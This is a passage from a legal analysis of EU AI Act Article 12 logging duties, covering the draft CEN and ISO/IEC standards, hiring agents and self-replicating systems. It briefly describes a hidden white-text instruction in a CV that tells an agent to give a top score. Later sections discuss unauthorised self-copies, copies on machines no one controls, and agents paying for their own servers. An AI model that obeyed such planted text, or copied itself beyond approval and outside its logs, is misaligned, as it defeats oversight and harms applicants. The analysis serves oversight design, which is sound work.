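| Payload: model version | Language model, December 2027 release | Helps to trace a change in scores to a change of model |
| Payload: output | Score 41 of 100; rank 212 of 340 | Records the result that the recruiter received |
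| Payload: linked entries | Extraction 88213; shortlist 5107 | Connects the steps before and after the ranking |

Someone comparing this entry with the CV would spot the mistake in the experience line within a minute. Without that line, the entry would show only a low score from a tool that seemed to be working.

Even this fairly full entry doesn't show how much the misread date lowered the score. To find out, someone would have to rerun the same model with the correct date, which is possible only if the vendor has kept that release. The entry also doesn't include the applicant's age or ethnic origin, so checking for discrimination would require data from elsewhere.

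The severity field is meant to help staff filter entries, but using it to decide which entries to keep is risky. One ranking among 340 can fairly be labeled "routine", so a vendor that kept only warnings and errors to save storage would delete the entry this applicant needs.

The entries are linked because ISO/IEC's draft requires logging functions to make connections between events traceable, but only if the connection is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. The case for linking is strong in hiring because the harm usually results from several steps together, such as a bad extraction, a low score and a recruiter who never scrolls down to rank 212.

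The ISO/IEC draft also includes log entries that people write manually, so a recruiter's typed note explaining an override could count as one. Because Article 12 requires automatic recording, such notes could add to a vendor's automatic logs but not replace them.

### Timestamps, protection and failures

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Which of these words the draft uses affects how much protection it offers.

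Log entries about events "should" have a timestamp, preferably in the international date format used in the sample entry, and should appear in the order the events happened. A timestamp "shall" be as accurate and precise as the type of event and the system's purpose require. Timestamps to the second are probably enough for a hiring tool, but a system that controls machinery may need milliseconds to show whether a warning came before or after an accident. VDE lists timestamps among the things that logs must capture, so the later clause on required information seems stricter than the recommendation that entries "should" have them.

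The draft requires the organisation to identify its requirements for protecting logs against changes and unauthorised reading. The clause doesn't prescribe a method, cryptographic or otherwise, so a vendor could formally meet it by deciding that password protection was enough. The draft also describes checks that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering, but only as something that logging "can" include. CEN's draft has one clause on log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy, and another on storage and retention. It defines integrity as both accuracy and completeness, so a log with missing entries would lack integrity even if nobody had altered the rest.

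Under the storage clause in the ISO/IEC draft, as VDE summarises it, firms should store long term only the logs they need for legal or regulatory purposes. These logs need persistent storage and secure backups. Firms also need rules on who can read, write or delete entries. For a hiring tool, a sensible rule would let recruiters read the entries on their own vacancies but not delete any.

Logging can fail, for example because the disk is full. A hiring tool could then stop ranking candidates, overwrite its oldest entries or carry on without a log. Stopping protects the record but interrupts the service, while overwriting could destroy entries that the vendor must still keep. ISO/IEC's draft requires the technical documentation to specify, where applicable, how the system handles such failures, and gives an overloaded log memory as its example, but it leaves the choice to the vendor. Another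 clause covers monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which is useful because a logger that has stopped writing may not log its own failure.

The same documentation must explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which to log, along with any limits on memory, storage and processing power. An authority could then compare the log with the vendor's account of what should be in it. The vendor must keep this documentation for ten years, so the reasons for leaving an event out will usually still be on record after the log is gone.

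### When the provider did not foresee the problem

Under both drafts, the provider chooses what to log based on its own risk assessment. The ISO/IEC draft requires the provider to consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones it should record. The provider can exclude an event at any of these steps. For example, a hiring tool could detect every date it read with low confidence, but its provider might judge these cases irrelevant, or relevant but too frequent to record.

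There are good reasons to let providers choose what to log. A list that suited both a hiring tool and an insulin pump would be either very short or full of entries that one of them could never produce. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC's draft, logging also adds complexity and can slow a system down. Recording more about each job applicant means holding more personal data. Logging needs can also change from hour to hour, so the draft allows a system to log more often during a cyberattack, for example.

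The weakness is that a risk assessment contains only the risks that somebody thought of. Suppose the hiring vendor has considered discrimination by age, sex and ethnic origin, and logs each score and the selection rate for each group. An update then causes the tool to misread CVs that list jobs from oldest to newest, a format that is common among people trained in some countries but that the vendor never considered. An analyst could find the fault a few months later if the log contained the extracted facts, but with only the scores, the analyst would see that some people did badly and could not find out why.

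The vendor also has an interest in logging less, because nobody can use a missing entry as evidence against the vendor. Most omissions will have more ordinary causes, such as a tight deadline or storage costs, but they affect the applicant in the same way.

The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and that the answer may change as users' needs and operating conditions change. It leaves open whether AI systems could adjust their own logging or people must do it. CEN's draft notes that a system may present risks that its provider did not identify before sale. It therefore includes a clause on the "continual reassessment of events to log", which treats the provider's first list as provisional.

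Reassessing what to log is better than writing a list once and never revisiting it, but it can't recover information that wasn't logged earlier. If the vendor learns of the CV problem in June and starts recording the order of jobs, it will have good evidence from June onwards but none for the person rejected in January. Something also has to prompt the reassessment. A complaint or an odd pattern in the monitoring data might do so, but the vendor can only spot a pattern that shows up in what the tool already logs.

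Requiring every system to log a small fixed set of information would close more of the gap. If each decision about a person left a record of the input, the output and the version of the system, an investigator could use old entries to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the vendor designed the log. The Act already requires a fixed set for remote biometric identification, though a limited one. For other high-risk systems, a vendor could conclude from its risk assessment that it needed much the same record, and in hiring it probably should. The strongest objection is privacy, because someone investigating a fault could also learn things about applicants that they would not want known.

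### Where the drafts stand, and who gets to see them

Neither document can yet give anyone a presumption of conformity. CEN's draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026. The Serbian standards body ISS (2026) lists a twelve-week ballot, which would have ended around 20 August. The drafters must then address the comments before the planned publication on 30 May 2027. The Annex III duties begin six months after that date, and any time the Commission needs to review the text before it is cited in the Official Journal will come out of those six months.

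ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. Smith reported in June 2026 that it had just reached the final draft stage, the last before publication. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page, gives the international text a 2026 number but still labels the European version a final draft. The European version is due to be published on 14 June 2027, fifteen days after the CEN standard that depends on it. That gap leaves vendors even less time to build a logging system around the finished texts, though a delay of about two weeks would do little harm.

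The people these rules affect have seen little of how the committee wrote them. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, records the group's objection that the public could not see the agendas and minutes of the joint committee drafting the AI standards, or find out who sat on it. The group wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

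The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in a decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption of harmonised standards* (2026). Anjinho accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve more civil society groups. But Anjinho stressed that measures key to carrying out EU law need a transparent process, and suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies, which are private, to open up their procedures.

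The suggestions do not give the public a right to see the committee's papers. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing final, approved harmonised standards, but it did not decide whether this also applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. An applicant could therefore expect to read CEN's logging standard only after its approval, too late to comment on what hiring tools should record. It is less certain that the ruling would also give access to ISO/IEC 24970, which contains much of the engineering detail, if the Official Journal cites only the CEN standard.

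## Which actions of AI agents must be logged?

An AI agent takes actions, such as searching the web, sending an email or changing a file, instead of only answering questions. The AI Act has no logging rule specifically for agents, so the answer depends on whether the agent is high-risk and whether the action is relevant to one of the purposes in Article 12(2). The high-risk test doesn't measure how much damage an agent could do. A vendor might not have to provide logging for a coding agent that can delete a company's entire customer database, but would have to provide it for a hiring agent that can only reorder a list of applicants.

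### How the Act classifies agents

*How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, confirms that agents are not a separate legal category. The Act doesn't define "agent", and people use the term loosely. But an agent usually contains a general-purpose AI model and has an interface, which is normally enough to make it an AI system. The ordinary rules therefore apply to agents, including the high-risk rules once they take effect, and developers of the underlying models have their own duties. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary, and its answer doesn't discuss logging.

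The European Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. The guidelines matter most for vendors that advertise an agent as able to do almost any office task. Under the draft, such an agent is high-risk unless the vendor consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. The Commission would consider the instructions, contracts, usage policies, marketing and technical documents together. A line in the terms of service that forbids hiring decisions would not be enough if the vendor's website had a video of the agent shortlisting applicants.

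Vendors could object that this stretches the Act. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside that purpose. Under the draft, however, it still matters whether high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. The objection is weak for a vendor that advertises an agent for any task, since that includes high-risk uses such as hiring. It is stronger when a vendor lists twenty office tasks, none of them in Annex III, but omits an exclusion for high-risk uses.

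A general agent that counts as high-risk would still need only the logs that serve the purposes in Article 12(2), so its vendor could skip logging a train ticket booking. But the vendor can't know in advance which customers will use the agent for hiring. The simplest solution is probably to log every tool call and let customers delete what they don't need once the minimum retention period ends.

The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. This would apply to agents that work together through linked actions, provided the combination serves a high-risk purpose. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the example of agents that supply data to a decision-making system. A vendor could not avoid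 the rules by having one agent read CVs and another score them, and then arguing that neither one selects anybody.

Adding a human doesn't change the classification either. If a recruiter has to approve each rejection, the agent's purpose is still to evaluate candidates. Under the draft, human involvement matters only as evidence that the agent's own task is minor enough for an exemption.

### The exemption for minor tasks

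Under Article 6(3), a system with an Annex III use is exempt from the high-risk category if it meets any one of four conditions, which the draft interprets narrowly:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews the result. An audit of old hiring decisions using anonymised data would qualify.
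- It performs a preparatory task, such as converting CVs to a common file format.

The provider decides whether a condition applies. It must document its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database. If the exemption applies, neither the provider nor the deployer has high-risk duties, including those in the logging articles. Authorities can ask to see the assessment, require corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

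The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. Nearly any agent that scores applicants does this, so it isn't exempt. Under the draft, a tool that only checks whether a lawyer is registered with the bar is exempt because its answer is either "confirmed" or "not confirmed".

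The draft is inconsistent about minor tasks within a larger group of agents. In one passage, the Commission keeps the exemption for procedural functions that are separable and don't feed into the assessment of a person's case. In another, it removes the exemption from any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that condition. Read literally, the second passage would make an interview scheduler high-risk as soon as a hiring agent used it. The narrower reading, which keeps the scheduler exempt, seems better. Agents are treated as one system because they influence a decision together, and scheduling an interview doesn't influence the hiring decision.

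### When a user becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1), a business that buys an agent takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose a vendor sells an agent for taking meeting notes and booking travel, and excludes recruitment in all its documents. An employer connects the agent to its applicant database and sets it up to rank candidates. The employer has probably changed the intended purpose, so it must make sure that the agent can log what Article 12 requires, which is difficult with somebody else's software. Article 25(2) requires the original vendor to help a new provider, but not if the vendor clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

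It is less clear whether a manager who once uses the same agent to rank ten CVs has changed its intended purpose or only ignored it. If the manager only ignored it, perhaps nobody has to log the ranking, because the vendor didn't sell a high-risk system and the employer hasn't become the provider of one. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle this.

Someone who uses an agent for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer and has no duty to keep logs. For example, a jobseeker can have an agent look for vacancies and rewrite a CV without recording anything. The draft also places these tools outside the recruitment category, because the candidate controls them and they are not part of the employer's selection process.

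The exclusion for personal use exempts the user but not the business that supplies the service. If a homeowner looks for a plumber on a platform whose AI ranks self-employed tradespeople, the draft treats the ranking system as high-risk, so the platform must keep the logs it controls, although the homeowner doesn't have to keep any.

### How much weight the draft guidelines carry

The Commission does not appear to have adopted final guidelines on high-risk classification by early December 2026. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) gives 23 July 2026 as the deadline for comments. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* that the Commission has promised the final version by the end of the year. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte writes in *High-Risk AI under the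 EU AI Act* that there is no formal timetable, but it still gives the original comment deadline of 23 June, so its account is probably the older one.

Even the final version of the guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, expects national authorities to follow them, according to its commentary *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. A vendor that disagrees with the guidelines should therefore have its reasons in writing. The guidelines also cover only classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, so for now vendors have to rely on Article 12 itself to determine what an agent must log.

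### One application, five actions

Suppose an employer buys a recruitment agent and uses it to fill a warehouse manager's job. On Monday 6 March 2028, the agent reads an applicant's CV. It uses a web search tool to check the applicant's last job and finds an article about a dismissal for theft, but the article is about someone else with the same name. It then asks a second agent to score the applicant's experience and receives a score of 38 out of 100. The first agent emails the applicant to request a missing safety certificate by Friday. It receives no reply, so the following Monday it changes the applicant's database record from "under review" to "withdrawn".

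This agent is high-risk because it evaluates candidates, and it can't be exempt because it profiles them. The second agent's score contributes to the outcome, so the two agents count as one system.

The table applies Article 12(2) to the agents' actions. An entry is "clearly required" if the provider or employer needs it to properly carry out at least one of the article's purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and monitoring it during use. These are interpretations, since no authority has yet had to enforce the duty.

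| Event | Is a log required? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the CV and extracts facts | Clearly required | A wrong or biased reading can cost someone the job |
| It searches the web and relies on an article | Clearly required | The article affects the assessment |
| It finds other search results but ignores them | Arguable | They may reveal a mistake, but contain data about strangers |
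| A second agent returns a score | Clearly required | The score affects the applicant's chances |
| The first agent gives the second its instructions | Arguable | They may explain the score, but Article 12 doesn't mention delegation |
| The agent asks for a certificate by Friday | Clearly required | Missing the deadline ends the application |
| It acknowledges receipt of the application | Not required | The message has no effect on selection |
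| It changes the applicant's status to "withdrawn" | Clearly required | The change removes the applicant from consideration |
| It reformats a phone number in the database | Not required | The number stays the same |

The entry on reading the CV doesn't need to include a full copy if the employer keeps the original for at least as long as the log. But it may need more than the extracted facts, because an applicant could hide an instruction in the file, such as white text on a white page telling the agent to give a top score. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) warns that the material an agent reads, such as an email inbox, can contain hostile instructions. If the log contained only the applicant's degree and years of experience, nobody could tell from it why the agent had behaved strangely.

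The search is the most important action in this case, because it brought in information that the applicant had not supplied and could not correct. Search terms alone would be of little use in the log, which should also include the passage that the agent relied on, because the website could change or remove the article. It is harder to decide whether to log the results that the agent ignored. They might show that the applicant's real profile was second on the list, but keeping them would mean storing details about unrelated people for at least six months.

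For the second agent, the log should record the score and which agent produced it. If the first agent can choose among several scoring agents and starts using one that the original conformity assessment did not cover, this could be a substantial modification. Whether an agent's copies of itself need the same treatment is a separate question.

Whether the instructions to the second agent must be logged is arguable, but the case for logging them is strong. Suppose the first agent asked for a score "taking into account a dismissal for theft". Without those words in the log, an engineer would see a low score for a well-qualified applicant and probably start looking for a fault in the scoring agent, when the fault was in the search. A vendor that leaves the instructions out of the log should be able to explain how else someone could find the error.

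Whether an email needs to be logged depends on its content. The Commission's draft exempts a separate tool that only acknowledges applications, because it cannot influence who gets the job. For the same reason, an acknowledgement is normally irrelevant to Article 12(2) even when a high-risk agent sends it. But the entry for the certificate request should include the address, the time and the deadline, since the applicant may have failed to reply because the agent used an old address.

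The database entry should show both the old and the new status, because the change overwrites the old one. In this case the new status is also misleading, because the applicant never withdrew. If the employer monitors the agent by counting applicants marked "rejected", it will miss this person and everyone else the agent removed in the same way, but it could use the log to count them.

None of these entries shows who authorised the agent to search for news about the applicant. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. They describe a tool call by the people and agents behind the request, the operation, its target and inputs, the limits of the delegated task,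 the time, and evidence of the source of the information that prompted the call. Article 12 doesn't list these details, but an entry containing them could show that a recruiter had asked the agent only to check the dates on the CV, which would help the employer's own monitoring.

### Would these logs be enough?

Even if every required entry is logged, it could be hard to reconstruct what happened. The search might be in the first agent's log, the score in the second agent's and the delivery of the email in the mail server's. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, argues that when a decision is spread over several agents, no single log captures all of it. The agents' records often have different formats and no common case number, and the instructions that explain an action may disappear when the task ends.

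Solozobov compares how many of six types of evidence four kinds of system produce without extra logging. The types are a decision's context, its logic, the limits or thresholds applied, signs of its quality, any human override or escalation, and its timing. A system of fixed rules produces five, a mixture of rules and machine learning produces three, machine learning with human review produces one, and a system of several agents produces none.

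The zero is weaker evidence against Article 12 than it appears. Solozobov reached these figures by analysis, not by testing real systems, and excluded simpler single agents. The comparison also counts only evidence that a system produces without added logging, whereas the Act requires providers to build logging in. Solozobov expects extra logging to make four of the six types of evidence partly available, but the underlying logic of the agents' models would remain hidden.

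To make a decision traceable across several agents, each agent would record the task it received, the reasons for its choices, the tasks it passed on and its output, with identifiers linking all the records. The reasons would need support from firmer evidence, such as the result of a permission check, because a language model can give a reason that had no effect on what it did. Every agent's owner would also have to cooperate, because part of the decision stays hidden if one company won't release its agent's records.

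Even a combined log may not establish whether the theft article lowered the score. It might show a search at 10:02 and a score at 10:04, but not that one affected the other. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can support such a finding only if it places the events in the relevant legal category, for example by marking the article as information about a criminal offence. The record must also show the connection on which the finding depends, here that the score drew on the article. Without both, the log can raise a suspicion but cannot confirm it. Protecting the log against tampering doesn't solve this, because an unaltered log can still lack the connection.

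Janssen also gives the example of whether a person could have intervened. A log may show that the agent had permission to email the applicant, but not whether any recruiter had the authority and time to stop it. Janssen accepts that such a log may satisfy part of the duty to record, and relies mainly on Article 14, which requires human oversight.

Janssen's argument is persuasive for single events, but experiments have yet to support it. In the planned test, three groups of experts would examine the same cases. The first group would get a plain log, the second a log that shows connections, and the third a log that shows both connections and legal categories. If the first group did as well as the third at answering questions about connections, the theory would be wrong or trivial. Janssen also leaves out discrimination because it involves patterns across many cases. This is a large omission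 for hiring, where discrimination is one of the main reasons for the high-risk classification.

Logs of an AI agent's actions can lack evidence about the people working with it. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share high-risk work, logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who was responsible and a lack of real supervision. For example, an employer's policy might be that the recruiter decides and the agent only assists, while in practice the recruiter approves sixty of the agent's decisions in five minutes.

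The log proposed in the paper would record the system's official role and the role it actually played. It would also record transfers of authority, the points at which a person was supposed to check the work, any corrections, and who made the final decision. The paper gives two examples, an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice. They illustrate what a fuller log could contain but are not evidence of how often ordinary logs fail.

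### The case for leaving the design open

Article 12 lets the provider choose how to log, so it doesn't require a single log, a particular format or labels for legal categories. The two recruitment agents could write to a shared log, or keep separate logs with a common case number, as long as the logs make the system's operation traceable to the degree its purpose requires. This freedom is especially useful for agents, because a log format for agents set by law in 2024 would probably have needed revision by now.

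This is a good reply to the problem of scattered logs. If nobody can combine the logs, the system's operation isn't traceable and the provider has breached the current Article 12, so a new rule for agents would add little.

The reply is less complete on whether the article lowered the score. The vendor could again argue that explaining one applicant's result is not among the purposes in Article 12(2). That argument seems weak here, because the connection between the search and the score would also reveal that the agent confuses people with the same name, which is a risk to every later applicant.

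Article 12 covers only automatic recording, which is the main limit on what must be logged about human supervision. The agent can log how long a recruiter had an application open before approving a decision and whether the recruiter changed anything, but not a manager telling the recruiters in person to approve everything. The conference paper is therefore right that a log of the software's actions alone can miss important failures, but a provider can't breach Article 12 by failing to record a conversation its system couldn't detect.

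Leaving the design open means that a provider may not discover that its logs are inadequate until somebody complains. An employer can reduce this risk by testing the logs before it buys an agent. It could give the logs of one completed application to someone who didn't build the system and ask why the applicant's status is "withdrawn". If that person can't trace the status back to the article about the theft, the employer should ask for better logs before signing the contract.

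## Must a system's copies of itself and its use of resources be logged?

The AI Act's logging provisions for high-risk systems do not mention copies a system makes of itself, or the computing power, servers and money it uses. Recital 110 mentions models that copy themselves, but it concerns the separate duties on general-purpose models. Whether a high-risk system must log its copies or resource use therefore depends on how one interprets the purposes in Article 12(2).

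*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Many business agents couldn't do this because they send requests to a model that another company runs and don't have its weights. But such an agent could still copy its code, instructions and access keys to a new server, where the copy would call the same model. Being ranked last by this kind of copy would hurt an applicant as much as being ranked last by a full replica, so the difference shouldn't matter for Article 12.

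Software can already copy itself and buy computing resources without a person's help. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes a program called EternalSeedBox, which pays for commercial servers in Bitcoin and runs each new copy of itself on one of them. Article 12 would apply to such a program only if it were an AI system with a high-risk use.

### Copying as an event in the original's log

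The original system must be able to record that it made a copy if this helps to identify a situation that may lead to a risk or a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 79* page shows that the Act defines such a risk by borrowing the term "product presenting a risk" from the EU's general law on market surveillance and limiting it to risks to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The borrowed definition, which CEN reproduces in its draft, also requires the danger to exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose or foreseeable use.

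Copying alone doesn't meet that test. If a hiring agent starts a second instance, uses it to score ten CVs correctly and shuts it down, no applicant is worse off. The danger arises when the employer doesn't know about the copy, because they might correct a biased scoring rule in the original while the copy still uses the old one, or delete an applicant's data while the copy keeps it. Article 12 covers situations that "may result in" a risk, so an event can be relevant before it has harmed anyone. On that wording, there is a strong case for recording unauthorised copying by any agent that evaluates people.

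An entry about the copying in the original system's log may be the employer's only clue that a second log exists. A vendor could object that the entry adds nothing because the copy's rankings need logging anyway, but that is true only if the copy keeps a log and somebody knows where to find it.

The link to substantial modification is less direct. A substantial modification requires an unforeseen change that affects compliance or the intended purpose, and a copy that ranks the same applicants by the same criteria has the same purpose. But the copy could affect compliance with Article 14, which requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it, because they can't interrupt a copy they don't know exists.

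Scholars have mainly examined how the concept applies to updates and changes in behaviour. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, compares it with the test in the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on EU product rules. Under that test, a modification makes a product new if three conditions are met: it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee; it changes the hazard or raises the risk; and someone makes the product available or puts it into service. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that this test fits agents badly because their behaviour can drift gradually, without a single moment of modification or a new release.

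Copying avoids only half of that problem. It happens at a definite time that a log can record, but nobody releases anything when an agent copies itself. However, the AI Act's own definition of a substantial modification doesn't require a new release, so the Blue Guide's last condition shouldn't decide whether copying counts as one.

Whether a new copy counts as a planned change depends largely on how broadly the vendor wrote its conformity assessment. If the vendor assessed the agent running on up to fifty servers, a copy on the third is a planned change, even if the employer had forbidden it. Schnurr notes that providers have a strategic choice in setting the scope of the first assessment, because it determines who must reassess the system later. A log may show whether the vendor planned for a copy without showing whether the employer allowed it, or the reverse.

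Schnurr recommends keeping routine changes outside the regime, in a paper that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. As a safeguard, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. A similar check would suit copying, because fifty extra instances over a year may matter even if each may be trivial alone. Counting them would require a log entry for each copy.

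The draft standards could cover such entries but do not mention them explicitly. CEN's draft has a clause on events that indicate potential substantial modifications, and unauthorised copying would naturally fit there. ISO/IEC's draft requires systems to log events that their own components cause, but a provider that never thought of copying might not select it as relevant.

### Is the copy the same system?

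Under Article 12(1), a system must be able to log events over its lifetime. If a copy is the same system, that lifetime continues as long as any copy runs, even after the employer shuts down the original. The vendor would then have to build logging that also works in the copies.

If the copy is a new system, the duties may never start, because they depend on somebody placing a system on the market or putting it into service. Under the definitions reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this means making the system available on the EU market for the first time, or supplying it for first use to a deployer or for the supplier's own use. Nobody supplies a copy that an agent made without permission, so treating it as new could leave the least supervised instance with the fewest obligations, which is a good reason to prefer the other reading.

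General product law offers some support for treating copies separately. The European Commission explains, in an answer about energy-efficient products, that each individual product can be placed on the market only once and must meet the rules in force on that date. How this works for software is disputed. The Eclipse Foundation's website hosts a discussion of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products. One contributor quotes the Blue Guide's view that placing on the market refers to each individual product, not to a type. Another concludes that two purchases of identical software are two products, although all copies offered on one download platform share the same market date. OSADL (2026), an open-source software organisation, warns that people interpret "product" differently and reports that the Commission relies on the Blue Guide.

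But these sources deal with purchases and downloads, where a customer who downloads a program a second time may receive a second product. An agent that starts another instance of itself supplies nothing to anyone, so the copy isn't a new product even on the view that every unit counts separately.

Nannini and colleagues ask how many AI systems an agent contains. An agent that delegates to three specialist agents could be one system or four, depending on whether the specialists are placed on the market independently or work only as internal components. An unauthorised copy is not placed on the market independently, so by this test it is part of the original system. The Commission's draft guidelines on linked agents, which the law firm Arthur Cox also summarises, would cover an original and a copy processing the same set of applications.

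The better reading is therefore that the copy remains the same system while it runs the same software for the same purpose. Changing either could make it a different system. Schnurr gives the example of a human resources department that reconfigures a hiring tool to assess existing employees for promotion, using data that the vendor never tested. This would probably be a substantial modification, which requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4).

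If a copy reconfigured itself in this way, it would be hard to say who had to arrange the assessment. Article 25 makes whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider, but an agent can't be a provider because it isn't a legal person. An employer that had forbidden the change could fairly argue that it hadn't modified the system. Schnurr raises a similar difficulty about agents that end up doing high-risk work no operator chose for them, and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the firm using it.

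### Copies on machines that nobody responsible controls

Even if a copy counts as the same system, the provider and the deployer each only have to keep the logs they control. If the copy writes its log to a machine that neither firm can access, nobody is required to keep that log.

An employer doesn't necessarily lose control of the logs just because the copy runs on a rented server. If the agent rented the server through the employer's account, the employer can log in, so the logs are under its control even if it learned of them a week late. An agent with its own money is a harder case. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines whether an agent could earn cryptocurrency, pay for its own computing and deploy copies of itself once it had saved enough. In one of its models for such copies, the original developer neither controls them nor profits from them. The company renting out the server would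 be no substitute, because it only supplies the machine and doesn't use the AI system that runs on it.

Corrective powers are similarly limited. Article 79(4) requires an operator to take corrective action for all the systems concerned that it "has made available on the Union market". A vendor could argue that it never made the runaway copy available. If an authority rejected this argument, it could order a recall, but the vendor would still have to find the copy.

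Two records could survive, the original's entry about making the copy, if the vendor designed the original to write one, and whatever the copy sends back. ISO/IEC's draft allows logging components to sit outside the AI system, so a vendor could have every instance send its entries to a central store and make the ranking function stop when it can't reach that store. The logs would then stay under the vendor's control wherever the copy ran, unless the copy had altered its own code.

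### Telling a copy from ordinary scaling

Most extra instances are harmless and intended. For example, an employer's software may start ten more instances of a hiring tool when many applications arrive on the last day before a deadline, then stop them overnight. Engineers call this scaling, and it can look technically identical to unauthorised copying because both may use the same command to the same cloud service.

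Self-copying and resource use can also be hard to separate by purpose. In one scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the testers ask agents to balance a changing workload and check whether they replicate themselves. In another, an automated process keeps shutting services down to reclaim resources, which threatens the agent with termination. An agent that starts a new instance in the first scenario may only be trying to handle the workload it was assigned.

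A log could distinguish them with four pieces of information about each instance.

| Field | Ordinary scaling | Unauthorised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Instance identifier | Ranker 07 | Ranker 13 |
| Parent | The employer's scaling software | Ranker 02 |
| Location | Approved server in Frankfurt | Unlisted server in another region |
| Authorised by | Scaling rule approved by the IT manager | No approval found |

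The last field, approval, is the most important and the easiest to get wrong. If the agent fills it in, the entry shows only what the agent wrote, so the record of approval should come from a source the agent can't edit, such as the scaling software or a permission check. A missing approval can also be worth logging, because CEN's definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't occur.

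Neither draft standard requires all four of these fields. In ISO/IEC's draft, the source identifier indicates which component, system, user or observer produced an entry, so a vendor could give all its instances the same label. The vendor's log would then show that the ranking component had scored 900 applicants, but not that an unapproved instance had scored 300 of them.

Article 12 probably doesn't require an entry every time an approved instance starts or stops, since routine scaling is rarely relevant to risk. The case for recording the instance identifier with each ranking is stronger. During an update, for example, some instances may run the new version while others still run the old one, and an engineer would need to know which instance scored a particular applicant.

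### Computing load, servers and money

Resource use appears in both draft standards, but only as an example. In CEN's draft, events can include changes in resource utilisation, such as processor use or bandwidth (the amount of data sent over a network). ISO/IEC's draft mentions "status snapshots", which record a system's state at one moment, including its memory use or active components.

Both drafts introduce these examples with "can", so a vendor that left processor use out of its logs would not breach either passage. The CEN example comes from a clause explaining what an event is. The next clause sets the requirements, under which the system must record events for the purposes in Article 12. A change in processor use, like a change in temperature (another of CEN's examples), belongs in the log only if it serves one of those purposes. ISO/IEC's example is also a weak safeguard against copying,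 because snapshots at 10:00 and 11:00 would miss an instance that started at 10:10 and stopped at 10:50.

Of the resources a system uses, computing load is the least likely to matter under Article 12. A hiring tool that uses 80% of a processor instead of 40% has usually just received more CVs. Load becomes relevant when it changes results, for instance if a tool short of memory reads only the first page of each CV, or an overloaded patient monitor sounds its alarm late. Providers of such systems should be able to log the shortage alongside the result it affected.

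Renting a server matters more because it changes where the system runs and where people's data goes. The new machine may lack the security that the vendor assessed, and the employer's staff may not be watching it. Logging the rental would normally help the employer monitor the system, so the argument for requiring it is nearly as strong as the argument for logging the copy.

Article 12 usually does not cover spending. If an agent wastes €4,000 on servers, the employer loses money, but nobody's health, safety or fundamental rights are at risk. CEN's draft counts property damage as harm only when it can lead to injury or to interference with fundamental rights. A purchase may still matter because of what the agent bought. For example, a €15 background report on an applicant is relevant because it could affect the ranking, and it would be just as relevant if it were free.

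*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* warns that agents that copy themselves could use so much computing capacity that they disrupt critical services. Computing load could therefore be a safety matter for a hospital, whereas the more likely effect for the employer in the hiring example is a slow website.

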